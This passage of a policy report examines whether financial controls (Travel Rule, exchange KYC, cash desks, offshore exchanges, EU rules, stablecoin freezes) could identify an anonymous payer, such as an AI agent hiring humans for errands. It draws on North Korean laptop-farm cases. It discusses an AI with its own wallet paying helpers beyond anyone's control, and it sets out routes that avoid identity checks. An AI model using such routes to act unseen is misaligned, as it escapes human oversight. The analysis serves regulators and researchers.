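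Supporters of the rules can reply that the law already limits what providers do with the data. The European Union bans commercial use, requires providers to protect the data against loss and unauthorised access, and generally requires deletion after five years. Providers must answer official enquiries about the data, but only those from the authorities in their own country that deal with money laundering and terrorist financing. These protections are weaker, though, once the data reaches a provider outside the EU. EU lawmakers recognised this problem and asked regulators for guidance on when a provider should reject or suspend a transfer because it can't send the data lawfully.

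The second objection is that providers can't do what the proposals ask. An exchange can check its own customer's passport, but it has no relationship with the owner of an outside wallet and can't make them produce one. Supporters can answer that the exchange need only check whether its customer owns the wallet, which a signed message can show, and refuse the transfer if they don't. This is workable and roughly Singapore's approach, but a helper could still receive the payment in their own wallet and then transfer it to the exchange.

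Strict rules may also push people away from regulated businesses. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument for bank transfers when they limited some checks on small payments to avoid "driving transactions underground". If receiving outside coins at an exchange became tiresome, some users would keep them in unhosted wallets and pay one another directly, so exchanges would see less than they do now. Supporters of strict rules can reply that most people still need ordinary money for rent and food, so they eventually have to return to an exchange. That reply is weaker if helpers can easily find a less demanding place to sell coins, or spend them without selling.

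Defenders of unhosted wallets ask why digital money should be treated differently from cash, which two people can exchange without reporting it. The usual answer is that cash requires a meeting or a courier, while a stablecoin can cross a border in seconds. This is a strong answer for remote hiring, especially when the payer is an AI. It is a weaker argument for making helpers and exchanges collect names, because the payer, who benefits from the speed, is the one party they can't reach.

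The EU regulation requires the European Commission to assess by 1 July 2026 whether transfers involving unhosted wallets need extra measures, including possible restrictions, and whether the existing ownership checks are effective and proportionate.

Any tighter rule would also have to specify whom the helper should name as the sender when the payer is an AI. The EU defines the sender of a crypto transfer as a person who holds an account or an address, or who orders the transfer. If an agent belongs to someone, that person is the natural answer, although the helper filling in the form probably doesn't know who it is. If an agent had created its own wallet and nobody was directing it, there would be no person to name, even if the helper answered every question honestly.

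## Exchange identity checks and North Korea's remote workers

The customer name that an exchange passes on under the Travel Rule comes from the exchange's own KYC check. Remote workers who earn money for the North Korean government have passed such checks under false names for years, so their cases show how KYC performs against people determined to evade it. The workers also hide their identities while paying people in the United States to do things they cannot do from abroad, much as an AI might when it needs someone to collect a parcel.

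### What a licensed exchange checks

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires businesses that transmit money to keep records, file reports and maintain controls against money laundering. Exchanges have not always complied. In its indictment of KuCoin, the US Department of Justice alleged that a "no-KYC policy" helped the exchange grow until about July 2023, and that many customers chose it for the anonymity.

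A compliant exchange asks a new customer for the usual personal details, a picture of an identity document and usually a selfie or short video. Software looks for signs of tampering in the document, compares the customer's face with the photograph on it and tries to judge whether a live person is in front of the camera. Later checks depend on how the customer uses the account. According to FATF's July 2026 update, exchanges should screen the wallets their customers deal with, watch for suspicious patterns such as rapid transfers, and look more closely at higher-risk unhosted wallets.

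Suppose the helper finishes the errands, opens an exchange account and sends in the $600 to sell it.

| Check | When the exchange makes it | Likely effect of the $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Document and face | At account opening | The helper has to pass, whatever the amount |
| Name against sanctions lists | At opening and when the lists change | None, unless the helper's name resembles a listed one |
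| Sending address | When the coins arrive | None, unless the payer's wallet has known links to crime |
| Unusual patterns | While the account is open | Probably none for a single deposit |
| Source of funds | After an alert, or for large sums | Possible but unlikely |
| Report to the authorities | When staff suspect a crime | Very unlikely |

An exchange that asks about the source of funds is asking how the customer got the money, and may request an invoice, payslip or contract. The helper could show the payer's messages, which would give the exchange a username and a description of the work. Collecting parcels for an unknown employer is common in fraud, so an honest answer might worry the exchange more than a vague one. The exchange could then hold the money while it investigated, or close the account.

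If staff suspect a crime, they send a suspicious activity report to the authorities, and the law forbids them from telling the customer. US rules have long required money transmitters to file these reports only for amounts of $2,000 or more. A report on the $600 would therefore be voluntary, unless the exchange connected it with other payments.

The withdrawal adds little to this. The helper's bank already knows who the helper is, and its records show money arriving from an exchange but not the payer's wallet.

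A payer who hired many people would be easier to notice. If 30 customers with nothing else in common received coins from one address, the exchange's software might flag the address, and staff could ask them what they did to earn the money.

### The $7.74 million complaint

North Korea sends skilled programmers abroad, many of them to China and Russia, and they take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. SecurityWeek reports estimates of roughly 3,000 workers abroad and another 1,000 inside the country, who bring in $250 million to $600 million a year. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) puts the figure at about $800 million. The government keeps an estimated 85–90% of what the workers bring in, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

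On 5 June 2025 the US government filed a civil forfeiture complaint over about $7.74 million in cryptocurrency and other digital assets. In a civil forfeiture, the government sues to take property it links to a crime, without having to convict anyone first. The US Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered* alleges that North Korean remote workers used fraudulent identification to get past their employers' checks. The employers, some of them blockchain companies, often paid in USDC or USDT.

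TRM Labs' *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $7.7 Million in Cryptocurrency* summarises the complaint. One company that hired two of the workers knew them as "Joshua Palmer" and "Bram Chen". Employers sent wages from exchanges to the workers' unhosted wallets. The workers pooled the coins and moved them into exchange accounts in false names, and from there the money went to two North Korean officials. Kim Sang Man, who worked from Vladivostok, runs an IT company under the defence ministry. Sim Hyon Sop represented the country's Foreign Trade Bank in Dubai. Between August 2021 and March 2023, Sim's wallet received more than $24 million, mostly from Kim's accounts, which he held using forged Russian identity documents.

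Screening against sanctions lists would have helped little at the time, even if both men had used their real names. The US Treasury listed Sim on 24 April 2023 and Kim a month later, after the $24 million had reached Sim's wallet.

Investigators connected more than 84 exchange accounts to the network, including some opened with false KYC documents. The exchanges' login records were more revealing than the documents, showing devices set to Korean, connections from Russia and the United Arab Emirates, and the same devices used by several supposedly different people. An exchange can look for shared devices among its own customers, as the Indian exchange in FATF's case study did. But some of these devices were used for accounts on several exchanges, which only someone with records from all of them could see.

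Tether froze some of the wallets at the request of US authorities, who seized others under warrants in 2022 and 2023. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million Laundered* quotes an FBI official who calls this one of the bureau's first successful seizures from North Korean IT workers. The $7.74 million is less than a third of what reached Sim's wallet alone. According to TRM Labs, a large part of that wallet's balance went to a trader in the Emirates who exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

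In this case the exchanges had false names for the recipients, while the payers were ordinary companies with nothing to hide. If an AI paid a human helper, the helper would probably have nothing to hide, but nobody could identify the payer.

### Christina Chapman and the laptop farms

North Korea's remote workers become hidden payers when they need something done in the United States. A company usually posts a laptop to a new remote employee, so somebody at an American address has to receive it, keep it switched on and install software that lets the real worker connect from abroad. The FBI calls an operation that does this for many workers a laptop farm. The security firm CrowdStrike, quoted by Help Net Security, says that without people in the country the workers would struggle to pass employers' location and identity checks.

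Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman*, she helped the workers between October 2020 and 2023. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, AZPM reports. Workers also tried and failed to get jobs at two government agencies, possibly because those agencies vetted applicants more closely. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and in July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), more than 300 US companies hired the workers.

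The judge also ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the North Koreans, according to Fortune (2025). Erick Prince of New York and Matthew Knoot of Nashville, whom US courts sentenced in May 2026, earned less.

| Helper | Period | Money the scheme brought in | Helper's pay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | October 2020 to 2023 | About $17.1 million | $176,850 | 1% |
| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% |
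| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% |

The sums for Prince and Knoot come from Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (2026). ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* confirms that the workers paid Prince $89,000. Knoot's figure is the amount he had to forfeit, which may not be exactly what he earned. If it is, he made a little under $1,200 a month, about the pay for two $600 errands. Chapman made closer to $5,000 a month.

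Chapman's farm operated for about three years and Prince's for more than four. Both received salaries for workers who were not who they claimed to be, and neither the employers' vetting nor the financial system stopped them early. The payments could easily have looked like ordinary wages because each came from a real company, often on a regular date, and the payroll often named a real American whose identity the worker had taken.

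### How the money reached the helpers

Much of this money moved through banks. According to SecurityWeek, Chapman received workers' wages through her own accounts and forged payroll cheques. The January 2025 indictment in Prince's case alleged that he and a co-defendant opened US bank accounts to receive salaries, as described in TechTarget's *DOJ indicts 5 individuals in North Korea IT worker scam*. Ten of the companies paid at least $866,255, most of which the defendants allegedly moved through a Chinese bank account.

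Somebody who receives the payer's income can keep a share of it. Chapman held the workers' wages, so she may not have needed a separate payment from them, and the money she forfeited included $284,555.92 that she had not yet passed on. Similarly, an AI that earned money online could have its customers pay a helper, who would keep $600 and send on the rest. Screening the AI's wallet would not help, because the AI would never send the helper any cryptocurrency. The helper's bank or exchange would still have the helper's name, and unexplained income from many companies would be easier to notice than a single deposit.

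Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold and rented identities to North Korean remote workers through a website. He managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host laptops, according to The Hacker News' *Ukrainian National Sentenced to 5 Years in North Korea IT Worker Fraud* (2026). He also arranged for his clients to move their pay abroad through money transfer services, so they did not have to open US bank accounts. A US judge sentenced him to five years in February 2026.

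Didenko's case may help explain how Chapman was caught. One of the computers in his scheme went to her laptop farm, and the authorities seized his website in May 2024, the month of her arrest, so the two investigations were probably connected. Investigators can also trace laptops by their delivery addresses, without any payment records. False tax records could have been another lead, since some of the workers' pay was recorded under the names of real people who had never earned it.

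### Cases from 2026

US courts were regularly sentencing such helpers by spring 2026. In April, two New Jersey men received nine years and nearly eight years for a scheme that brought in about $5 million from jobs at more than 100 companies. Prince and Knoot each got 18 months in May, and Help Net Security counted them as the seventh and eighth US laptop farmers convicted in five months.

In October the Justice Department announced the arrests of Michael Bostelle in Pennsylvania and Juan Pena Carrillo in Texas. The indictment alleges that their scheme ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and earned over $3 million from more than 70 companies. According to Vicens, in *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown*, the Americans involved lent their names and personal details for a share of the proceeds. In September the FBI had searched more than 40 suspected laptop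 farms in Texas. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that the department did not answer when asked whether the searches and arrests were connected.

Two weeks after that announcement, the Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering the workers' cryptocurrency. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that one has allegedly laundered at least $3.5 million since January 2025 and the other about $3.5 million since 2024. If the accusations are true, workers in Russia could turn wages into usable money through a local broker without passing an identity check at a Western exchange.

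In an October warning, which Greig also reports, the FBI said that North Korean workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs and attend interviews for them, and sometimes to do the work itself for a fraction of the salary. They pay Americans to host laptops, ship packages, appear on camera and verify fraudulent identities. They look for people under financial stress, and usually claim to be East Asians who need a temporary presence in the US or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. According to the FBI, they have also hired people to threaten companies and laptop hosts in person.

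An AI could send the same requests and tell the same stories. The helpers dealt with strangers remotely, did some of the work in their own homes, and in some cases didn't know who they were working for. WaterISAC's *FBI PSA* (2025), a summary of an earlier FBI warning, describes the US-based helpers as "both witting and unwitting".

### How often remote checks fail

In its July update, FATF warns about deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice) and synthetic identities (invented people presented as real), and asks supervisors to take controls against both into account. In the case it cites, fake recruiters used invented profiles and deepfake video interviews to win people's trust, then stole more than $1 million, mostly in stablecoins. The case shows that deepfakes can fool a job seeker, but it is weaker evidence about exchanges because nobody in it used a deepfake to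 pass a KYC check.

FATF gives no error rate for remote identity checks, and the North Korean cases don't supply one either. A check can go wrong by accepting an impostor or by rejecting an honest customer. The rate that matters for catching impostors is

false acceptance rate = impostors accepted / impostors who applied

An exchange doesn't know how many impostors it has accepted, since it would have closed the accounts of any it detected. The forfeiture complaint reveals some of them. Even if all of the roughly 84 accounts had been opened with false documents, which TRM Labs does not claim, they could have come from 100 such applications or from 10,000. The success rate would be about 84% in the first case and under 1% in the second.

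A laboratory could measure the rate by testing a system with fakes it had made itself, but the result would need careful reading. If a system accepts a share p of impostors, and one group makes n separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a false acceptance rate of 2%, a single attempt by an impostor would almost always fail, but 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one account. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and exchanges can make them less so to some extent by recognising faces, documents or devices they have already rejected. Both a state with thousands of workers and a program could make many attempts.

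Even a perfect deepfake detector would miss a real person who completes an identity check for someone else. The FBI has warned that Americans are verifying identities for North Koreans, which suggests this already happens, and the marketplace RentAHuman carried offers of money for verified accounts in its first weeks. Fortune reports that North Korean remote workers build personas on real identities, some of which they buy from Americans. The US Department of Justice said of five guilty pleas that some helpers had supplied their own identities. When a helper does this and also completes the check, the document is authentic and the face matches it, so the exchange has to rely on later signs, such as logins from an unexpected country.

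If an AI paid someone to open an exchange account for it, the exchange would likewise have a real name on file, that of the person the AI had hired.

### An honest helper

North Korea's workers had to deceive exchanges because US sanctions barred them as customers. A person who collects parcels for an AI usually has no reason to deceive an exchange. They can open an account with their own passport, log in from their own phone at home and, if asked, truthfully explain that someone online paid them for errands. Their account would show none of the signs that exposed the 84 accounts. Better document checks and deepfake detectors would help the exchange confirm the helper's identity but would reveal nothing about the payer.

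Most of the people arrested in the North Korean cases have also been helpers. National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* reports charges against 14 people in October 2026 and two arrests, both of Americans. According to the indictment, ten of the defendants are in China, where US authorities probably can't arrest them. In the January 2025 case, police arrested two Americans and a Mexican, while the two North Koreans remained at large.

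Prosecutors could at least name some of the people behind the scheme, including Sim, Kim and the ten defendants in China. They had years of records from officials and workers who reused the same devices, accounts and contacts. A payer who sent one helper $600 would leave far fewer records. The police could get the helper's passport details, bank account and login history from the exchange, along with the address of the wallet that paid.

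## Cash desks, offshore exchanges and spending without cashing out

A helper who sells the $600 of cryptocurrency on a licensed exchange must first show an identity document, so investigators can later find out who ran the errands. The helper could instead swap the coins for banknotes at a cash desk, sell them on an exchange in another country, or spend them directly. Whether any of these involves an identity check depends largely on the size of the payment and where the helper lives.

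### What a cash desk has to check

At a cash desk, the customer sends coins to an address the desk shows them, often as a QR code, and a clerk hands over the cash. Some desks are counters in currency-exchange shops, some are unmarked offices, and some send a courier with the money.

Under FATF's standards, anyone who exchanges cryptocurrency for cash as a business is a crypto service provider, which needs a licence or registration and has to identify its customers. But unless something looks suspicious, a provider need not carry out the full check on a one-off customer until the transaction exceeds $1,000 or €1,000. A country that adopted only this minimum would let a desk change $600 of cryptocurrency into cash for a stranger without seeing a passport.

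The Tyee (2025), a Canadian news site, reported that some crypto cash machines in Canada made only light checks below $1,000. Joseph Iuso, head of the Canadian Money Services Business Association, told the site that some operators did too little to detect customers splitting large sums into small ones. Closer monitoring would help catch them, but a helper cashing out $600 isn't splitting a larger sum.

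Many countries also do not yet supervise the desks. In FATF's 2026 survey, 95 of 130 jurisdictions said they required crypto service providers to have a licence or registration, but only 76 had ever issued one. FATF's evaluators rated 59 of 149 jurisdictions as meeting or mostly meeting this requirement.

### Testing the desks

The fullest account of test visits is a November 2025 report by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). An ICIJ reporter and Richard Sanders, an American blockchain investigator who volunteers for Ukraine's national police, visited more than a dozen businesses in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The reporter saw more than $130,000 change hands, and the staff rarely asked for identification. At one desk in Kyiv, the reporter exchanged 1,200 USDT for $1,200 in cash, with no fee. The only paperwork was a form confirming a Telegram username.

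A Toronto Star reporter working with ICIJ sent 2,000 USDT to a courier service that operates in several countries. The service asked for no name or document, only for proof that the person collecting the cash had sent the coins. Experts told ICIJ's Canadian partners that the transaction probably broke Canadian law. According to Mugglehead, a news site that retold the Canadian broadcaster CBC's account of the investigation, the cash came from a money-transfer business registered with FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency, which would mean that registration did not lead to an identity check in this case.

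Sanders chose which desks to investigate, so they were not a random sample, and ICIJ does not say how many of them asked for a document. The Ukrainian desks may not have broken any law, since a senior police official told ICIJ that they operated in a regulatory vacuum. Every exchange for which ICIJ gives an amount was larger than $600, and a smaller one is unlikely to attract more questions, though some desks might not want such a small customer. The average transaction at another Kyiv desk was around $15,000, and a money changer in Dubai was unimpressed by $5,000.

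Estimates of how many desks exist are rough. RUSI writes that Poland, where Laken Pavan went from Denmark to sell his bitcoin, reportedly has over 200. A participant in its workshop said investigators had identified 15 operators on one Toronto street. ICIJ's *Canada revokes dozens of crypto firms’ registrations* reports that the Toronto Star counted 50 businesses advertising crypto services along one road in the area, most of which appeared to be operating unlawfully. The two Toronto counts may differ because RUSI's covers only informal cash services.

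Crystal, a blockchain analytics firm, found that Hong Kong's cash desks handled at least $2.5 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024. Its head of intelligence, Nick Smart, told ICIJ that people also use such desks for legitimate purposes, such as sending money to relatives abroad. Nobody can say how much of the total is legitimate, because the desks keep few records of their customers.

### Why the trail goes cold

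RUSI considers the conversion of crypto into cash both the most important and the most vulnerable part of the chain that funds saboteurs. Coins can pass between unhosted wallets indefinitely, but a recruit who needs banknotes has to get them from someone. That exchange ought to give the police an opportunity to act, but RUSI calls informal cash desks a "major blind spot".

Tracing software labels the addresses of big exchanges but often misses those of cash desks, so investigators who followed the $600 from the helper's wallet to a desk might not know it was one. Alona Katz, who leads the cryptocurrency unit at the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, told ICIJ that her team often traces stolen savings to what look like desks in Ukraine, but then cannot find the business's name or street address.

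Someone can label a desk's address by visiting the desk and making a transaction. Sanders has used this method to add the owners of more than 11,200 addresses to a shared database run by the analytics firm Chainalysis. But a visit can take an hour and requires money to exchange, while a desk can create a new address in a moment for free. Some desks in Dubai did so every other day. One trader there said he changed addresses every 10 to 15 days because customers sometimes brought "fishy coins", which could lead an exchange to block the account of anyone he later paid from the same wallet. His latest address had received more than $2 million in two weeks.

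RUSI concludes that mapping all the desks is effectively impossible, and recommends making them use fixed wallet identifiers, or at least ones that an auditor can check. Investigators who traced the $600 to a desk would then know which business to ask. The proposal would help most if desks also had to record their customers' identities, since otherwise investigators would depend on a clerk who might not remember the customer. It would not affect desks that never register.

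Cash desks trade with the large exchanges, which should know who holds the accounts involved. An exchange could therefore identify some of the people behind the desks without anyone visiting a shop. ICIJ found that customer accounts at Binance, Bybit and OKX were sending large sums to desks that often asked for no identification. Accounts at Binance received more than $400 million over two years from the courier service that the Toronto Star tested. Binance told ICIJ that it works with law enforcement worldwide, but did not directly answer questions about these transactions.

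A desk that asks no questions mainly protects the helper, since the payer never deals with it.

### Enforcement in Canada and Britain

Canada has done the most about cash desks since the test visits. ICIJ reports that a March 2026 FINTRAC memo, which the Toronto Star obtained through a records request, describes a substantial portion of these services as "knowingly facilitating money laundering". The memo is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence for this claim. FINTRAC removed a dozen crypto firms from its register that month, and then another 23.

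Bronskill (2026), in *Financial transactions watchdog steps up action against money service businesses*, reports that FINTRAC revoked the registrations of 82 money service businesses of all kinds in the 2025–26 financial year, up from 12 the year before. The agency told ICIJ that by July it had revoked the registrations of 123 crypto businesses since January. The two periods overlap by three months, but even if all 82 revocations fell in those months, at least 41 crypto firms must have lost their registration after the end of March.

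Former officials were not fully convinced. Denis Meunier, a former deputy director of FINTRAC, pointed out that two of the firms it deregistered in March had registrations that expired in 2024. A spokesperson replied that a business generally stays registered while the agency reviews its renewal, according to Wealth Professional's *Fintrac crypto crackdown tests real bite of Canada’s AML regime*. A larger weakness is that revocation only affects businesses that registered, and the Toronto Star had found dozens that hadn't. To deal with those, FINTRAC or the police would have to find the shop and act against its owners.

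In April 2026, Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, carried out its first operation against illegal peer-to-peer crypto traders, together with the tax authority and a regional police unit. They visited eight premises in London and told the traders to stop (FCA, 2026). Evidence from the visits is helping several criminal investigations. No peer-to-peer crypto trader was registered with the regulator at the time, according to City AM's *Eight London sites raided in peer-to-peer crypto trading bust*, so anyone running such a business was breaking the law. The Block's *UK FCA carries out first crackdown on illegal peer-to-peer crypto trading* (2026) notes that fuller British crypto rules are due in 2027.

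In May the FCA amended its announcement to clarify that people who trade on a personal basis do not need to register. A helper could therefore sell $600 of USDC for pounds to a friend who wanted it, without using a cash desk and without either of them having to show anyone a document. A regulator could hardly police every such swap, and few people would want it to.

### Exchanges in another country

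An offshore exchange serves customers who live outside the country where it is incorporated or located. According to FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026), international standards require governments to license or register only the providers created or located in their own territory. Governments may also choose to cover any provider that serves their residents. The FATF survey published in July shows how they have used this option.

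| Who must have a licence or registration | Jurisdictions | Share of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Only providers based there | 50 | 44% |
| Providers based there and some based abroad | 39 | 34% |
| Only some providers based abroad | 4 | 4% |
| Another arrangement | 21 | 18% |

Of the 114 jurisdictions, 43 (38%) said that their rules reach at least some foreign providers. The base of 114 is probably too large, because only 95 jurisdictions said in answer to another question that they had a licensing law in force. Among jurisdictions that license domestic providers, the share that also covered foreign ones changed little, from 37 of 80 (46%) in the 2025 survey to 39 of 89 (44%) in 2026.

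If the helper lives in one of the 50 and opens an account with a foreign exchange, any requirement for an identity check has to come from that exchange's own country. Registration there may mean little. In October 2025, FINTRAC fined Cryptomus, a payments platform registered in Canada, about 177 million Canadian dollars for failing to report suspicious transactions, including some linked to ransomware and sanctions evasion. The platform supported dozens of Russian exchanges, according to *Canada Fines Cybercrime Friendly Cryptomus $176M* (Krebs, 2025). Its official address was a Vancouver building that dozens of other money businesses also listed, though none of them was physically there. The Investigative Journalism Foundation, a Canadian newsroom, found 90 money businesses, including six crypto exchanges, registered at one building in the city, but none of them was operating there.

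A foreign exchange can also break the law of its customers' countries for years. OKX, one of the largest exchanges, is based in the Seychelles and had an official policy of blocking customers in the United States, but it sought them out anyway. FATF recounts that from 2017 to November 2022 it let customers open accounts and trade without an identity check. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty in the US to operating an unlicensed money-transmitting business. FATF accepts that some offshore providers break the rules because they misunderstand them.

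Investigators may struggle to get records even when an exchange has a local office. When French authorities asked one such exchange about certain customers, it replied that another branch of its group served them. In several cases like this, the branch was in a country with weak regulation or none. Spain's financial intelligence unit got the same answer and found that the supposed branch was an outside company that only processed data. That company had no licence and disputed the unit's right to ask it for anything. If Spanish police had traced the $600 to such an exchange, they might not have been able to get the helper's name even if it was on record.

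The helper still has to get the money out of the exchange, and this step depends more on the country where they live. According to FATF, offshore exchanges commonly sign up customers in India with little or no KYC, although Indian law requires them to register. They take deposits through Indian payment systems and pay out to Indian bank accounts through locally registered companies. The helper's bank would know the helper's identity, but it would see a transfer from an intermediary and might not connect the money with cryptocurrency.

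Some exchanges hide by opening an account at a licensed exchange and posing as an ordinary customer. The licensed exchange sees one account holder trading, but the coins belong to many people it has never checked. FATF reports that these accounts process illicit transactions far above what a retail customer would normally handle. A careful exchange could notice this, but one $600 sale among thousands would not stand out.

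Governments can respond by warning the public, having apps removed from app stores, cutting an exchange off from local banks, and prosecuting. According to FATF, Nigeria's securities regulator used a network of financial intelligence units to learn from foreign counterparts who really owned certain offshore exchanges. Cutting an exchange off from local banks looks the most promising of these measures for stopping an errand payment, because the helper usually wants local currency. It would also stop honest customers from withdrawing their money, and might send some of them to a cash desk instead.

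### Keeping the coins and spending them

A shop that takes stablecoins for its goods is not exchanging money for customers, so FATF's standards do not treat it as a crypto service provider, and it does not have to apply the KYC rules for such providers. In Dubai, Sanders bought a 100-gram gold bar from a jeweller for 13,000 USDT. Several yacht-charter firms and a helicopter service told ICIJ that they accepted USDT, and a seller of waterfront flats said they took crypto "but not officially".

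These examples are weak evidence about a helper with $600, who is more likely to spend it on groceries than on luxuries. Everyday spending is more plausible where the local currency loses value quickly, as it has in Argentina, and people already keep savings in dollar stablecoins. A helper there might prefer 600 USDC to a bank transfer in pesos. They could keep the coins, pay a landlord who accepts them, or sell some to a neighbour who wants dollars. It is unclear how common this is, and large transaction totals don't show it because they also include trading and transfers between one owner's wallets.

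Some governments try to prevent such spending. In the 2026 survey, 21 jurisdictions banned crypto service providers outright and 12 banned some activities. FATF says partial bans often forbid payment in cryptocurrency but allow people to invest in it. Sixteen of the 21 reported taking action against illegal providers, compared with nine of 17 a year earlier, and FATF warns that bans are hard to apply without such action. A ban also leaves the helper with no lawful business to sell to, so whoever buys the coins has good reason not to keep records.

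A payment card linked to a stablecoin balance is an off-ramp, closer to an exchange than to direct spending. When the helper buys groceries, the card company sells enough coins to cover the bill and the shop receives ordinary money. A bank or licensed payment firm normally issues the card and has to identify the cardholder, as an exchange would, so the helper gives a name before spending anything. This check is less dependable for the prepaid and corporate cards that Visa excluded from its agent wallets.

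### The European Union's new rules

The EU is closing several of these gaps through two regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The first is the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since a transitional period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. Any business that exchanges cryptocurrency for money in the EU, including a cash desk in Poland, now needs authorisation, which lets it serve customers in every member state. An unauthorised exchange based outside the EU may serve EU customers only if they approach it entirely on their own initiative.

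That exception will be hard to police, because an exchange can claim that a customer found it unprompted, and a regulator has to show that an advert or a paid promoter came first. But the rule moves the EU out of the group of jurisdictions that look only at where a provider is based.

MiCA also requires issuers of stablecoins tied to an official currency to be authorised before anyone offers their coins to the EU public. Tether, which issues USDT, was not authorised, so exchanges stopped trading USDT for EU customers by early 2025. A helper paid in USDT might have had to convert it elsewhere before using an ordinary exchange, where a helper paid in USDC could sell directly. The rule may have sent some USDT holders to less regulated places.

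MiCA governs who may run a crypto business, while anti-money-laundering law requires those businesses to identify their customers. That law currently consists largely of directives, which each member state writes into its own legislation, so the rules for one-off customers vary by country. A single regulation will replace much of this from 10 July 2027. Crypto service providers will then have to identify one-off customers and verify their identity even for transactions below €1,000, and carry out the full set of checks from €1,000 upwards. The regulation will also ban them from offering anonymous accounts.

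Under these rules, a cash desk in Warsaw could not lawfully exchange the $600 without identifying the helper. The EU will then be stricter than FATF's minimum where that minimum is weakest. Compliance will depend on inspectors visiting the desks, because a business that ignores the threshold today could also ignore the new rule. Neither regulation stops the helper from selling the coins to a friend or paying rent with them.

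## Stablecoin freezes by Tether and Circle

A helper who pays the rent with the $600 of stablecoins, or sells them to a friend, may never deal with a business that checks identity. But Tether, which issues USDT, can block it in any wallet, and Circle can do the same with USDC. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper for businesses, warns that a firm holding its own keys can still lose the use of its stablecoins this way.

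### How a freeze works

The smart contract behind each coin stores a list of blocked addresses as well as its table of balances. The issuer freezes an address by instructing the contract to add it to the list. Whenever someone tries to move tokens, the contract checks the list and cancels the transfer if the address is on it.

The USDC contract checks both the sender and the recipient, so a blocked address can neither send nor receive USDC, according to *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by AMLBot, which sells crypto compliance tools. A blocked USDT address can't send but can still receive, according to *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021). If Tether blocked an AI agent's wallet, the agent's customers could keep paying USDT into it, and that money would be stuck too.

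A freeze covers only one issuer's coin. After Tether blocked a wallet in July 2024, the wallet's owner kept moving Circle's USDC from the same address, according to BeInCrypto's *Tether freezes USDT Huione Group* (2024). Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody could have frozen the bitcoin that Laken Pavan's Russian handler sent him.

Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and create the same number in another wallet, such as a victim's or a government's. In a 2024 fraud case that AMLBot describes, the FBI traced stolen bitcoin to addresses on the Tron blockchain and asked Tether to freeze them. Tether then issued new USDT to repay the victim. TRM Labs told US regulators in a comment that recovering money from a frozen bank account can take months or years in court. *Stablecoin Blacklisting*, a guide by the crypto company Spark, reports that Tether froze $1.26 billion in 2025 and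 destroyed about 56% of it. Circle can't destroy tokens in other people's wallets on its own, so frozen USDC stays where it is until Circle lifts the block.

### Who can ask for a freeze, and how long it takes

Tether's terms allow it to freeze tokens when the law requires it, or when Tether "in its sole discretion, determines it is prudent to do so". Police usually identify a wallet and then send Tether a legal request. The company works with more than 275 law enforcement agencies in 59 jurisdictions, according to AMLBot, and says it also blocks wallets on sanctions lists. Tether sometimes acts without a court order. In July 2025 an exchange customer reported a hack, and Tether froze $85,877 in the customer's wallet to protect the funds.

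Circle's policy gives only two grounds for blocking an address: a threat to the security of the USDC network, such as the theft of the keys that create new coins, or a law, regulation or court order. According to Spark, Circle's chief executive said in April 2026 that the company would not freeze coins without a court order. The standard looks less strict in an early case from July 2020, when the body that then governed USDC blocked an address holding $100,000 after a request from law enforcement.

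Very few freezes match a public sanctions listing. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, examined 2,113 addresses that Tether and Circle had blocked on Ethereum by August 2025. They matched only 41 (2%) to the US Treasury's sanctions list. (They put the unlisted share at "over 94%", but their counts give 98%.) Another 139 appeared in US court records, and 461 showed a pattern typical of phishing. They found no public explanation for the other 1,472, about 70%. Police can request a freeze without any public government announcement, but outsiders often can't check why an issuer acted.

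Freezes vary widely in speed. *Onchain Enforcement*, by the blockchain security firm Range, found that issuers often block an address within 24 hours of a US sanctions listing, and typically within a week, but that they had blocked only 32 of the 88 listed addresses it checked. A USDT freeze needs approval from several Tether signatories, and AMLBot estimates that criminals have withdrawn about $78 million since 2017 between a freeze request and its execution. Tether confirmed the delay but said that requiring several approvals prevents anyone from freezing money alone, and that it had already frozen or reissued more than $2.7 billion.

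Even the fastest of these times is slow compared with a payment. Pavan's bitcoin reached him about a minute after his handler announced it, and a stablecoin transfer can be just as quick.

### How much the issuers have frozen

| Count | Coverage | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin, Mei and Wang | Not specified in the citing paper | Over $4 billion | Over $1 billion |
| AMLBot | Ethereum and Tron, 2023–2025 | $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses | $109 million at 372 addresses |
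| Wu and colleagues | Ethereum, November 2017 to August 2025 | $1.41 billion at 1,990 addresses | $108 million at 123 addresses |

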